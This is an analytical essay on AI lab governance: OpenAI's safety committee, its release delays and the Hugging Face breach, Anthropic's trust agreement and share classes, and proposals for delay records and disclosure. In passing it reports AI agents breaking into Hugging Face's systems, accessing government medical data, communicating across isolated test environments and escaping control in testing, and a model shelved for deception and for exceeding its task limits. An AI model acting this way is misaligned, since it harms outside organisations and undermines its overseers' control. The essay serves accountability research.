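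If this is true, even a regulator with a signed agreement, a right to regular meetings and subpoena power could not get a full account. These are one side's allegations, and a company that expects a lawsuit has reason to answer subpoenas narrowly. The state sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so the court may never decide whether OpenAI kept to the memorandum.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted in response to private questioning by the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state included that number in a public court filing, but the memorandum did not require it to share what it learned.

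The state and OpenAI could publish a short notice after each meeting without revealing sensitive details. The notice would give the date, the people present, the subjects covered and any documents OpenAI had handed over. It could confirm that the meetings take place and that the state has the SSC's approval contract. Not For Private Gain would then no longer have to presume that the meetings take place and would have better evidence that the approval right exists, though it would still need the contract to know how far that right extends.

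## Records of safety reviews and delayed releases in 2026

Almost everything the public knows about how OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has used its power over releases comes from two transcript pages of testimony by its chair, Zico Kolter, in *Musk v. Altman* on May 12, 2026. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, without pushback, and that many other times it had delayed a model by asking for information or more data before its final review.

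### What the testimony leaves out

Not For Private Gain found the testimony encouraging but noted that it lacked details about when and why the committee had acted. Kolter's account doesn't identify either model or establish how long the delays lasted or what OpenAI changed before going ahead. A delay could mean a two-day wait for an unfinished report or two months of retraining.

The missing dates matter because the committee had the power to delay releases thirteen months before the agreements with California and Delaware. The Decoder reported that OpenAI gave the committee this power in September 2024, when it became an oversight body under the board. If both requests came before the agreements, they are weak evidence that the committee has kept its authority since the restructuring. Not For Private Gain's conclusion that OpenAI complies with the condition on halting releases is reasonable,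 but it depends partly on the assumption that nothing changed in October 2025.

Outsiders also don't know how many models the committee reviewed. Under the 2024 arrangement, senior management was to brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases. Two formal delays would suggest a demanding committee if it had reviewed five models, but one that nearly always agrees if it had reviewed forty.

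The informal delays may be more important than the formal ones. Part-time directors can have a lot of influence by refusing to finish a review until they get better data. But Kolter's description would also cover a launch that was delayed because someone forgot to attach a chart.

Even this limited disclosure required a lawsuit. In an interview carried by Fortune (2025) six months before the trial, Kolter said that his committee could request delays but declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential. He later answered the question in open court without revealing anything about how any model worked. Elon Musk had sued over OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, so his lawyers had no particular reason to ask the follow-up questions that would interest campaigners. The testimony does not cover anything the committee has done since May 12, and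 it does not oblige OpenAI to provide updates.

### When the committee heard about the Hugging Face incident

Two months after Kolter testified, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, from the company's own technical report, that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble before the attack. In May, a team noticed agents in supposedly separate test environments communicating with each other, but did not understand the significance. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required".

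There is no public evidence that anyone told the SSC about any of this at the time. The earliest statement that mentions the committee appears to be OpenAI's July 21 admission that its models were responsible (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on the strict new controls it was introducing and on their effects. The committee therefore knew by July 21, but by then the attack was over and Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly.

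If the committee heard about the problem in June, it shares responsibility for letting the tests continue. If it heard only in July, OpenAI's staff had made several important safety decisions without it. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the date the committee was told.

After the attack, OpenAI gave the SSC a larger role. As executives at other AI companies demanded more details, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) on July 24 that the company was conducting a thorough review "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". On July 28, OpenAI added that it would go over the completed review with the SSC and its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group that assesses dangerous capabilities.

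The SSC can reasonably oversee a review of the company's engineers, but a full review would also cover what the committee knew and whether it should have acted sooner, and the committee is badly placed to oversee that part. The outside investigators could not review the committee's conduct in its place. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety research groups, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune (2026). The decision of June 27 falls outside that period, and their 91-page report concentrated on how the agents had worked together. OpenAI had also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help check what the models had done inside the affected networks.

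News of incidents may not travel quickly at OpenAI. Jackson (2026) wrote in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the company had apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. That delay was in telling an outside government, so it doesn't show that the SSC waited as long to be told.

*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the state's lawsuit over the attack by saying the case targeted a problem faced by "every major AI lab". OpenAI has a point, since Anthropic's and Meta's models had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. But if every lab has such incidents, it would be even more useful to know which labs' governance bodies hear about them.

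### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI slowed or stopped work on its models at least three times in August and September 2026, and it publicly announced or explained each decision. On August 7, it said that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as required by its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that a White House official confirmed the company had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

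Later that month, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training based on rewards) remained on hold. Axios also reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that many Astra workloads would stay paused until they met a tougher security standard.

On September 28, news broke that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to overstep its limits when pursuing a task. It "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

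| Delay | Model | Reason given | Who decided | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two formal requests before May 2026 | Not named | None | SSC | Unknown |
| Slower development, August 2026 | Astra | Possible critical cyber capabilities | "OpenAI" | By September 1, OpenAI planned to release it "soon" |
| Training pause, August 2026 | Several, including Astra | Security after the Hugging Face attack | "OpenAI" | Largest run restarted on August 28 |
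| Cancelled release, September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and exceeding its task | "OpenAI" | OpenAI planned to reuse the base model |

The public knows which body made the two requests that Kolter described but not which models they concerned. It also doesn't know which people or body inside OpenAI made the later decisions, although the models and reasons are public. Jain explained the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra but may not have ordered it. Her team, the Safety Advisory Group, Sam Altman or the SSC could have made the decision, or managers could have made it and then informed the committee.

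OpenAI's written rules don't resolve the question. Not For Private Gain noted that the Preparedness Framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. The framework, dated April 2025, predated the restructuring and did not reflect the Safety and Security Committee's power to require safeguards or stop a release. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would update the document.

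If managers cancelled the release on their own, the decision reflects well on them, but a new chief executive might choose differently. If the SSC insisted on it, this was the third formal use of its power and the first that outsiders could connect to a particular model. Paul Christiano had joined the committee less than three weeks earlier, but there is no evidence that he influenced the decision.

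Jackson called the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that OpenAI had acted without any government, and argued that no private company should decide alone whether such a model is safe enough to release. His article discusses who should make these decisions but does not mention the SSC, the committee with the legal power to make them. He could leave the committee out because OpenAI had said nothing to indicate that it took part in this decision.

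Jackson also expected some people to dismiss the cancellation as marketing. He pointed out that it came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe AI. These drawbacks make a publicity stunt less likely, but they don't help identify who decided to cancel despite them.

OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so its conditions for doing so matter at least as much as the cancellation. Outsiders would need to know which tests the next version had to pass and who could declare that it had passed. Without that information, they cannot tell whether OpenAI has fixed the model or only renamed it.

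### Approvals under Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has been clearer about who decides. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes the company's current Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the policy, Anthropic writes Risk Reports on its models, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on the resulting plans to develop or release a model.

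There is one exception. If Anthropic's case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that its systems add relatively little to the risks that other companies' AI poses anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

Anthropic put the extra check in a sensible place. Almost any company in a race can argue that its rivals would do the same or worse, so managers under pressure will find it an attractive argument. The rule also gives the trustees a direct say in a safety decision, when they otherwise act mostly through the directors they elect.

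But the exception covers only one kind of case, and its wording leaves room for judgment. A Risk Report could rely heavily on the comparison with competitors, or mention it briefly after several other arguments. If the two executives also judge how heavily the report relies on it, management decides when it needs the trust's permission. Sharma asks who makes sure the company gets the required approvals before proceeding, and how management, the board and the trust would resolve a disagreement.

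Sharma cites no case in which the board and the trust gave or refused this approval, and none appears to be public. Perhaps Anthropic has never relied heavily on the argument. The two bodies could also have approved a report privately, or one could have objected and persuaded management to change its plans. Anthropic could remove most of the uncertainty by briefly stating in every Risk Report whether the exception applied and, if so, when each body voted and the result.

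According to Sharma, Anthropic's registration statement says that a specialist team analyzes each model's usefulness to cyberattackers before release, and that the results may lead the company to delay the model, restrict access or withhold it from general use. This describes possible outcomes but does not record any that occurred. The filing also describes a board committee that helps oversee safety, a description that could fit a committee with a veto or one that only receives briefings.

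### What a delay record should contain

Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the SSC required safeguards or delayed a model. Sharma wants companies to specify who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it and what must change before work restarts. He also wants them to name the person responsible for any override and record the reasons before the release, so that a chief executive cannot proceed first and explain later. The format below combines these demands and adds the details missing from OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures. The example is invented.

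| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | The request for approval, the launch date planned at that time, the decision and the actual release | Request March 2; planned launch March 16; decision March 12; release April 20 |
| Model | Its public name, or a fixed code if it has none | Model B |
| Reviewing body | The body that decided, how many members took part and any recusals | Safety committee; four of five members, one recused |
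| Evidence seen | The test reports and outside evaluations, and when the body received them | Two internal reports on March 2; one outside evaluation on March 9 |
| Decision | Approval, approval with limits, delay or refusal, and the vote | Delay, by three votes to one |
| Management's position | What management requested, and whether it objected to the decision | Requested full release; objected in writing |
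| Conditions | What had to change, and when the body confirmed the change | Better monitoring; confirmed April 17 |
| Override | Who went ahead without approval or against the decision, by what right and why | None |
| Publication lag | When the company published the entry, and the reason for any extra wait | July 19, 90 days after release; no extra wait |

A reader could work out from this entry that the committee had the main test reports for ten days and the outside evaluation for three, and that it delayed the launch by five weeks against management's wishes.

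The planned launch date is probably the easiest field to manipulate. Managers who expect a delay could record a late date to make the committee's effect look small. They could also record an impossibly early date, so that delays from ordinary engineering problems would later look like the result of a strict committee. To limit this, management should submit the date with its request for approval, and the committee should keep its own copy.

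The company should record every review, including those that end in immediate approval, so that readers can compare the number of delays with the number of reviews. It should also record a delay whenever a launch slips after the committee asks for something, even if the committee never formally requests more time. Otherwise, the record would leave out the delays that Kolter said had happened "many other times".

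The record should also include decisions about testing. A record limited to releases would have omitted OpenAI's decision in July to resume the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. The most capable model involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no release review would have covered it.

Management's position is the hardest field to fill in honestly, because an executive who dislikes a decision can call the committee's chair instead of objecting in writing. But if management has requested a full release and the committee orders a delay, the record shows that they differed, even if nobody admits to an argument. The committee should write the entry, and management could attach a reply.

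### Secrets and candor

OpenAI has told the public that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and that GPT-6.1 Astra was unusually deceptive. These are among the more sensitive facts a delay record could contain, so their disclosure weakens the objection companies could raise that such a record would expose secrets. The name of the body that stopped the release would be of no use to a hacker and little use to a competitor. Some details do deserve protection, such as an unfixed security flaw or the launch date of an unannounced product, but usually only for a while.

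The other objection is that people speak less freely if they know that outsiders will read about what they said. A committee member might hesitate to admit confusion about a test result, and an engineer might soften a warning. Some of the best evidence comes from the US Federal Reserve. Its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, taped its meetings to help staff write the minutes, and members generally believed that the staff erased the tapes afterward. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chair, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the Fed had kept transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay.

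Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used this as a natural experiment, comparing how members spoke when they thought nobody outside would read their words with how they spoke once they knew people would. They used software to sort the transcripts' language into topics and to measure, among other things, how wide a range of topics each member covered and how closely the member's speech resembled Greenspan's. They expected publication to matter most to less experienced members, who still had reputations to build, so they compared how much those members' speech changed with how much their more experienced colleagues' speech did.

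They found that after the change, less experienced members covered more topics and cited more data when the committee discussed the state of the economy, which suggests that they prepared better. When the committee discussed what to do about interest rates, these members interjected less, covered fewer topics and spoke more like Greenspan. The researchers measured influence by whether colleagues took up the subjects a member had raised. Less experienced members became more influential by this measure, so Hansen, McMahon and Prat concluded that the benefit of better preparation probably outweighed the harm from conformity. However, the measure tracks what members talked about, not whether they set better interest rates.

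Better preparation would help a safety committee of part-time directors who have to read long technical reports. But the conformity is more worrying there than the overall result suggests, because a safety committee is most useful when a member is willing to contradict the chair or the chief executive. A five-year wait did not prevent this conformity at the Fed, so a shorter one probably wouldn't either.

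This is a good argument against publishing transcripts of safety reviews. It is much weaker against publishing a delay record, which would contain the decision and the evidence but not who said what. The Fed draws a similar distinction. It publishes each interest rate decision on the day of the meeting, with the names of any members who voted against it, and the minutes three weeks later. On a committee as small as the SSC, readers might guess who cast a lone dissenting vote even without a name. If this discouraged dissent, the committee could leave out the vote count.

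Companies have several ways to publish less than the full record at once:

- **Delayed release.** The company publishes each entry after a fixed period. Five years would be far too long for AI, because a model can be obsolete within one. Ninety days after release would usually give engineers time to fix a flaw, and the entry would still concern a model that people use.
- **Redacted release.** The company blacks out the details of tests and weaknesses but leaves the dates, the body, the decision and any override. Someone outside management should approve the redactions, or executives could hide an embarrassing disagreement by calling it a security matter.
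- **Count-only release.** The company publishes how many reviews, delays and overrides took place each year, and how long the delays lasted. This reveals almost nothing sensitive, but it also can't show whether the committee delayed a dangerous model or a minor update.

Counts alone would improve only modestly on Kolter's testimony. Redacted entries published after 90 days would be much better, and OpenAI could give the full versions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware immediately. If a company cancels a model, the deadline should run from the decision, because one that starts at release would never begin for a model like GPT-6.1 Astra.

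## The Anthropic trust agreement after its publication in October 2026

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed the registration statement for its share offering. It attached the Long-Term Benefit Trust's agreement (Exhibit 99.1) and the charter it planned to adopt on going public (Exhibit 3.3). Outsiders had been asking for the trust agreement since at least May 2024. The filings confirmed that the trust elects most of the board. They also showed that the founders kept considerable power over the trust, and that almost nobody outside the company can sue to enforce the agreement.

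### The five classes of stock

Anthropic's registration statement describes five classes of common stock. The public can buy only Class A.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
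| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | General matters, with one vote per share and 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, but the founders have a large one. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offer price of $83. After giving away the 80% of their equity they have pledged, each would still hold about $4 billion.

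The Class F share keeps its 50.1% however much stock Anthropic issues. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote it, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. Until then, public investors can decide a general vote only when the founders are divided. Anthropic warns them in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes.

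In early October, loops could not tell from the charter who legally counted as a founder. The legal term turned out to cover fewer people than the company's everyday use of the word. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reported that Mann is not part of the founders' company, although Anthropic says it is still fair to call him a cofounder.

Class E stock is also new, and according to Rijo, an employee who joins a competitor loses it. This stops rivals' staff from voting on Anthropic's governance, but it also takes the vote from anyone who moves to another AI company because they object to how Anthropic is run.

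Investors evidently accepted these terms. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, describes the classes in the same way, except that Anthropic would authorize Class E just before the offering closed instead of on completion. The amendment listed 825 million shares at an expected price of $70 to $78 each. A day later, Anthropic (2026) announced a sale of 980 million shares at $83 each.

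### How secure the trust's majority is

The trust elects four of the seven directors, but Sharma found that the proposed charter sets additional approval requirements for one of those four seats. The trust needs that seat for a majority of the board. Sharma doesn't say whose approval the charter requires. If the rule calls for a larger majority of the trustees, the choice stays inside the trust, but if the founders or other directors must consent, they could refuse every candidate and keep the trust's freely chosen directors in the minority.

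The trust would also lose its majority if a seat were empty, as it did during the vacancy in early October. Outsiders should therefore watch how long the seat with the extra requirement stays empty and, if Anthropic ever discloses votes, whether the director who fills it votes with the trust's other directors.

Because the trustees serve one-year terms and elect one another, they can easily replace a colleague who does little, but they can also drop one who disagrees with them. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) adds that Frazier thought the founders' role in selecting the first trustees could help the mission or give people reason to question the trustees' independence. Only one of the first five trustees remains, which weakens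 the concern about independence, although each later trustee was elected by earlier ones.

Frazier saw no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The trust therefore influences a particular release mostly through the directors it elects. The exception is its right to approve certain Risk Reports, which comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a document Anthropic can revise much more easily than its charter.

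Although the trust is meant to check management, its power over the board also made it possible for a senior manager to sit on the nominating committee, which most listed companies reserve for independent directors. Because the trust elects most of the directors, Anthropic qualifies as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. Her position probably matters most for the three board seats that the trust does not fill itself.

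### Who can overrule the trust

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company for as long as Class F lasts, and that they can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Stokel-Walker describes the structure as very difficult to change because several parties have to agree. The 75% and 85% thresholds that readers found in the older charter applied to classes of stock from before the offering, so they no longer reliably show what an override requires.

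Requiring employees' support seriously constrains the founders only if employees might vote against them. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly the whole staff sided with the chief executive against the board within days. Anthropic's employees could easily do the same if the trust blocked a product that their jobs and savings depended on. But some of them joined because of the company's stated concern for safety, and the founders would have to persuade them in a vote that would be hard to keep secret. The requirement is better than letting the founders act alone, though it would be weakest in a crisis like OpenAI's.

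Before the filing, Fried (2026), a Harvard law professor writing with a doctoral student, compared AI companies' guardians to the independent board of Ben & Jerry's. Unilever accepted that board when it bought the ice cream maker in 2000, and the board later sued Unilever. Fried argued that the risk of such conflicts might lead investors to insist on a way to remove the trust, which could explain why Anthropic had a "kill switch" that a supermajority of investors could use. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

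If Mowshowitz is right, founders and employees can now do what Fried thought investors could do. This protects the trust from a hedge fund or a large commercial partner, but not from the executives it is supposed to supervise. Anthropic argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true of these seven people, but the trust would have little purpose if everyone could rely on them to be good stewards.

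The balance changes after the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once Class F has gone. KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so that nobody could replace all the directors at one annual meeting. Class T has no expiration date, but the filing also allows for it to disappear or pass to someone with no commitment to the mission. In either case, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

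### Who can enforce the agreement

Sharma found that four kinds of party can enforce the trust agreement:

- voting trustees;
- Anthropic itself;
- the holder of the Class F share, which is the founders' company;
- an outside shareholder or group with at least 10% of the voting power of "Non-Trust Voting Shares".

Outside shareholders must have held their 10% continuously for at least a year and must keep it throughout the lawsuit. The 10% calculation excludes the Class F share and shares owned by trustees.

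Trustees would have good reason to sue if Anthropic refused to seat a director they had elected. If the trustees neglected their own duties, perhaps by leaving a board seat empty for a year, Anthropic and its founders could sue them, but might be happy with an inactive trust. They would have a much stronger motive to sue trustees who obstructed them. A dissenting trustee might also sue, if the agreement lets one trustee do so alone. Otherwise, the only enforcer independent of both the trust and the founders is a very large shareholder, who would probably care more about profit than the mission.

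In 2024, critics worried that the enforcement clause might secretly let investors control the trustees. The 10% threshold makes this unlikely for outside investors. Nobody seems to have worried that the founders' company would have its own enforcement right, regardless of how much ordinary stock it held.

A high threshold serves the legitimate purpose of stopping a competitor or short seller from buying a few shares and tying up the trustees in court. But a 1% threshold would also have kept out nearly everyone with a trivial stake, and a stake that size would still have cost more than $9 billion.

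### What a 10% stake would cost

Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit. This implies about 17 billion shares in total, worth about $1.4 trillion at $83 each. Class N shares don't vote, so the cost of reaching the threshold depends on how much of the stock is Class A. The estimates below assume that Class A shares are the only "Non-Trust Voting Shares".

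| Class N as a share of all stock | Class A shares | Shares needed for 10% | Cost at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (the fund's shares alone) | 16.1 billion | 1.61 billion | $134 billion |
| 20% | 13.5 billion | 1.35 billion | $112 billion |
| One-third | 11.3 billion | 1.13 billion | $94 billion |

The figure in the first row is close to the maximum, since Amazon and Google also hold Class N shares. These figures are approximate because the 5% is rounded and the offering added new stock, but around $100 billion is a fair estimate of the cost.

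Anthropic said the offering came to 1.127 billion shares, including those the underwriters bought under their option. An investor who bought all of them would have spent $93.5 billion and would have reached the threshold only if about a third of all Anthropic's stock was non-voting. That investor would have had about 5% of the general vote and no say in electing the trust's directors. Anyone who first bought shares when trading began on November 19, 2026, had to wait a year before they could sue under the agreement.

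Shareholders could find it harder to keep 10% of the Class A shares than to reach it. If Anthropic increased the number of Class A shares by 5% during the case, a shareholder with exactly 10% would drop to about 9.5% and no longer qualify. The number of Class A shares would also rise if Amazon or Google sold Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, because those shares would generally convert to Class A. A cautious group would want to hold several billion dollars' worth of extra stock.

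Large index funds and pension funds could combine their holdings instead of buying new shares. But they would have to agree to sue a company whose stock many of them must hold anyway, and then keep their coalition together for years. Sharma notes that these limits do not apply to every shareholder remedy. Delaware law, for instance, lets shareholders with $2 million of stock in a listed PBC (about 24,000 shares at $83 each) sue over whether its directors balanced profit and public benefit. Such a lawsuit would be about the directors' duties, not the trustees' duties under their agreement.

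### How earlier readings of the trust held up

People who studied the trust from public fragments did fairly well on the board and less well on who could overrule the trustees.

| Earlier claim | What the filings revealed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The trust elects four of seven directors (loops) | It does, but one seat has extra approval requirements | Mostly right |
| The founders would get special voting rights just before the offering (loops) | Anthropic planned to issue the Class F share immediately before the offering closed | Right |
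| Amazon and Google hold no voting shares (Anthropic's general counsel) | The partners' Class N stock votes only where the law requires it | Right |
| A few large investors might easily overrule the trust (Stein-Perlman) | Mowshowitz names founders and employees | Right to suspect an override, wrong about who could use it |
| The trust can stop company decisions (Bilanz) | It acts mainly through directors, apart from certain Risk Reports | Overstated |
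| Stockholders with enough stock for long enough can enforce the trust (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) | The minimum is 10% for a year | Right, but the founders' right was missing |

Early readers did not anticipate that a founders' company would hold 50.1% of the general vote, or that employees would have voting stock. The company's existence became public about a month before the full filing, when The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* described it. Stein-Perlman and others had mostly pictured a contest between the trust and outside investors, with the founders somewhere in between. The filings showed that outside investors had very little power and that the founders were the trust's main counterweight.

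### What Anthropic has not published

The 33 exhibits also include an investors' rights agreement, a stockholders' agreement and a founder agreement. The investors' rights agreement was still private when loops wrote in early October. Rijo's inventory does not list the separate voting agreement that loops feared might bind the trust's appointments. The stockholders' agreement is now the best place to look for any similar promise.

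The same inventory lists no separate contract on the trustees' right to information, although Anthropic's lawyers described one in 2023. Anthropic may have moved this right into the trust agreement or another exhibit. If it did not, the contract is still private, and it is one of the most important documents about the trust because trustees need to know about a dangerous model before they can act on it. Campaigners could ask Anthropic which document contains the right and whether its terms have changed since 2023.

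Large parts of the commercial contracts are blacked out. Most of the missing information, such as chip prices, has little to do with governance, but the missing revenue targets are relevant. Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. Because Anthropic withheld the targets, outsiders cannot tell whether delaying a major model by three months would put that money at risk, or how much pressure directors would be under to release it.

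The exhibits contain the trust's powers but no history of their use. They do not establish:

- who first suggested each of the trust's directors;
- what information the trustees have requested, and whether Anthropic ever refused;
- whether the trust has voted on a Risk Report, and with what result;
- what earlier versions of the trust agreement said, and who approved the changes.

Anthropic could easily publish earlier versions of the trust agreement. Readers could then compare them with the current text to see whether the trust gained or lost power as the company prepared to go public. The SEC's rules don't require a company to file superseded versions of such an agreement.

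### Whether the trust can withstand commercial pressure

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and its membership supports this view. The four trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former central banker and a physicist who advises the government on national security. Anthropic's filing lists AI safety first among the trust's intended areas of expertise, but the last trustee known mainly for work in that field, Paul Christiano, left in April 2024. The current trustees may be very good at noticing when executives are evading a question, but they would need expert help to judge whether a safety test was any good.

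Anthropic presents the trust as stronger than this. When it announced Ben Bernanke's appointment, it described the trust as an independent body that "works to hold Anthropic to its mission". The registration statement is more careful, describing the trust as "intended to operate as" an independent body that "generally" has authority over a majority of the board. Lawyers add such words to avoid promising too much, and the extra approval for one seat is a good reason for "generally".

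The law professor Maroussia Lévesque is more skeptical of the whole approach. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compared Google's ordinary corporation, OpenAI's changing structure, and Anthropic's public benefit corporation and trust. It concluded that all three companies put financial interest first when it conflicts with their mission, largely because AI costs so much to develop. This is too strong as a general rule, since OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra at some commercial cost. But no public record shows Anthropic's trust forcing the company to give up revenue, so the trust agreement alone isn't enough to refute Lévesque's conclusion.

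Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, spoke with Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor who studies unequal voting rights and companies' duties to people other than shareholders. They discussed what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Voting rights are part of the answer, because Anthropic's public shareholders cannot dismiss the board for missing a revenue target, which gives its directors more freedom than most. But the founders and employees, who can overrule the trust, still have a great deal of money in the stock.

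Sharma suggests asking the chief financial officer to model a 90-day delay before approving a launch. Mowshowitz's figures allow a rough estimate. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand and third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, so its adjusted costs that quarter were about $15 billion. Even if it earned nothing for 90 days, those costs would use up only about 11% of its cash. Delaying one model would cost far less, because customers would keep paying for the existing ones. Anthropic could therefore afford to obey a trust that insisted on a delay. The harder constraints are about $800 billion in computing commitments, Google's undisclosed revenue targets and the fear of falling behind competitors.

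### Why Anthropic published the agreement

Securities law best explains the timing of the release. Campaigners had asked for the agreement for more than two years, but Anthropic released it only when it filed publicly to sell shares.

Anthropic had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC by June 1, as Fortune reported at the time. Anthropic said this gave it the option of going public once the SEC finished its review. Companies that use the confidential process must file publicly at least 15 days before formally marketing shares to investors. Anthropic filed publicly 23 days before its registration took effect on November 18, so the agreement was published at about the time the rules would have required it.

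The exhibit number leaves open the possibility that Anthropic filed the agreement voluntarily. The SEC's exhibit list has specific numbers for voting trust agreements and material contracts, and 99 is the number for additional exhibits. Anthropic may have believed that the agreement fitted none of the required categories and filed it anyway. An ordinary voting trust pools stock that shareholders already own, whereas this one holds a special share created for it. But leaving out the agreement would have been risky, because the trust elects most of the board and investors could have sued over a registration statement that omitted something so important about who controls the company.

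There is little sign that the campaign changed Anthropic's mind, but it did produce readers who already knew which clauses to look for. Anthropic could have published the agreement at any time since 2023, and it chose to sell shares to the public, so company choice and legal duty both played a part. For OpenAI, too, a public offering would probably do more than another open letter to reveal the contract behind the Safety and Security Committee's approval right.

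### What Anthropic must disclose next

Anthropic now has to follow the reporting schedule for listed companies. The dates below assume that its financial year ends on December 31.

| When | What Anthropic owes |
|---|---|
| Normally within four business days | A Form 8-K on events such as a director's resignation over a disagreement or an amendment to the charter |
| By March 31, 2027 | Its first annual report, for 2026 |
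| By April 30, 2027 | Details of its directors, their independence and the board's committees, in the proxy statement or an amended annual report, if the first report left them out |
| By December 31, 2027 | Its first annual shareholder meeting under Nasdaq's rules, with a proxy statement beforehand |

The first proxy statement will therefore probably appear by the end of April 2027. Anthropic could delay it until later in the year by putting the details about its board in the annual report. Either way, the company will have to explain why it counts as a controlled company. This explanation would have to change if the trust ever lost its right to elect most of the directors, so outsiders can easily check for that every spring.

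Changes to the trust agreement may be harder to track. Companies must normally file amendments to earlier exhibits with their regular reports, unless the rules no longer require the original exhibit. If Anthropic filed the agreement voluntarily, it could argue that it doesn't have to file amendments. That argument would be weak for a major change to the trust's power over the board, but stronger for a change to the trustees' terms or their access to information. Anthropic could settle this by promising to publish every amendment within four business days, the deadline that already applies to amendments to its charter.

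## Annual reports on mission and governance

The annual report that Anthropic now owes the SEC is mainly about its business. Public benefit corporations (PBCs) must also report on their public purpose, and campaigners want those reports to cover governance bodies too. Outsiders could then learn what OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had done without another lawsuit, and could compare each year's report with the last. The main drawback is that the company writes the report.

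### What Delaware law requires

Section 366 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which applies to both Anthropic and OpenAI's business, requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement at least once every two years. It covers how the company has promoted its stated public benefit and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. The statement must include:

1. the objectives the board has set;
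2. the standards the board has adopted to measure progress;
3. objective facts, based on those standards, about the company's success in meeting the objectives;
4. an assessment of that success.

The board therefore chooses the standard, and the company assesses itself against it. If a board chose the number of safety papers as its standard, the company could comply by reporting the count. The section does not require a PBC to mention a trust or safety committee, or any dispute with one.

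In Delaware, only stockholders are entitled to the statement, and the company doesn't have to use anyone else's standard. Many other states are stricter because they adopted versions of a model law that calls for a yearly public report assessing the company against a third party's standard. A Delaware PBC's charter or bylaws may require more frequent statements, publication, and an outside standard or certification.

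Campaigners could ask companies to put all three requirements in the charter, where any attempt to drop them would be public. A company that publishes a report voluntarily can stop publishing it after a bad year.

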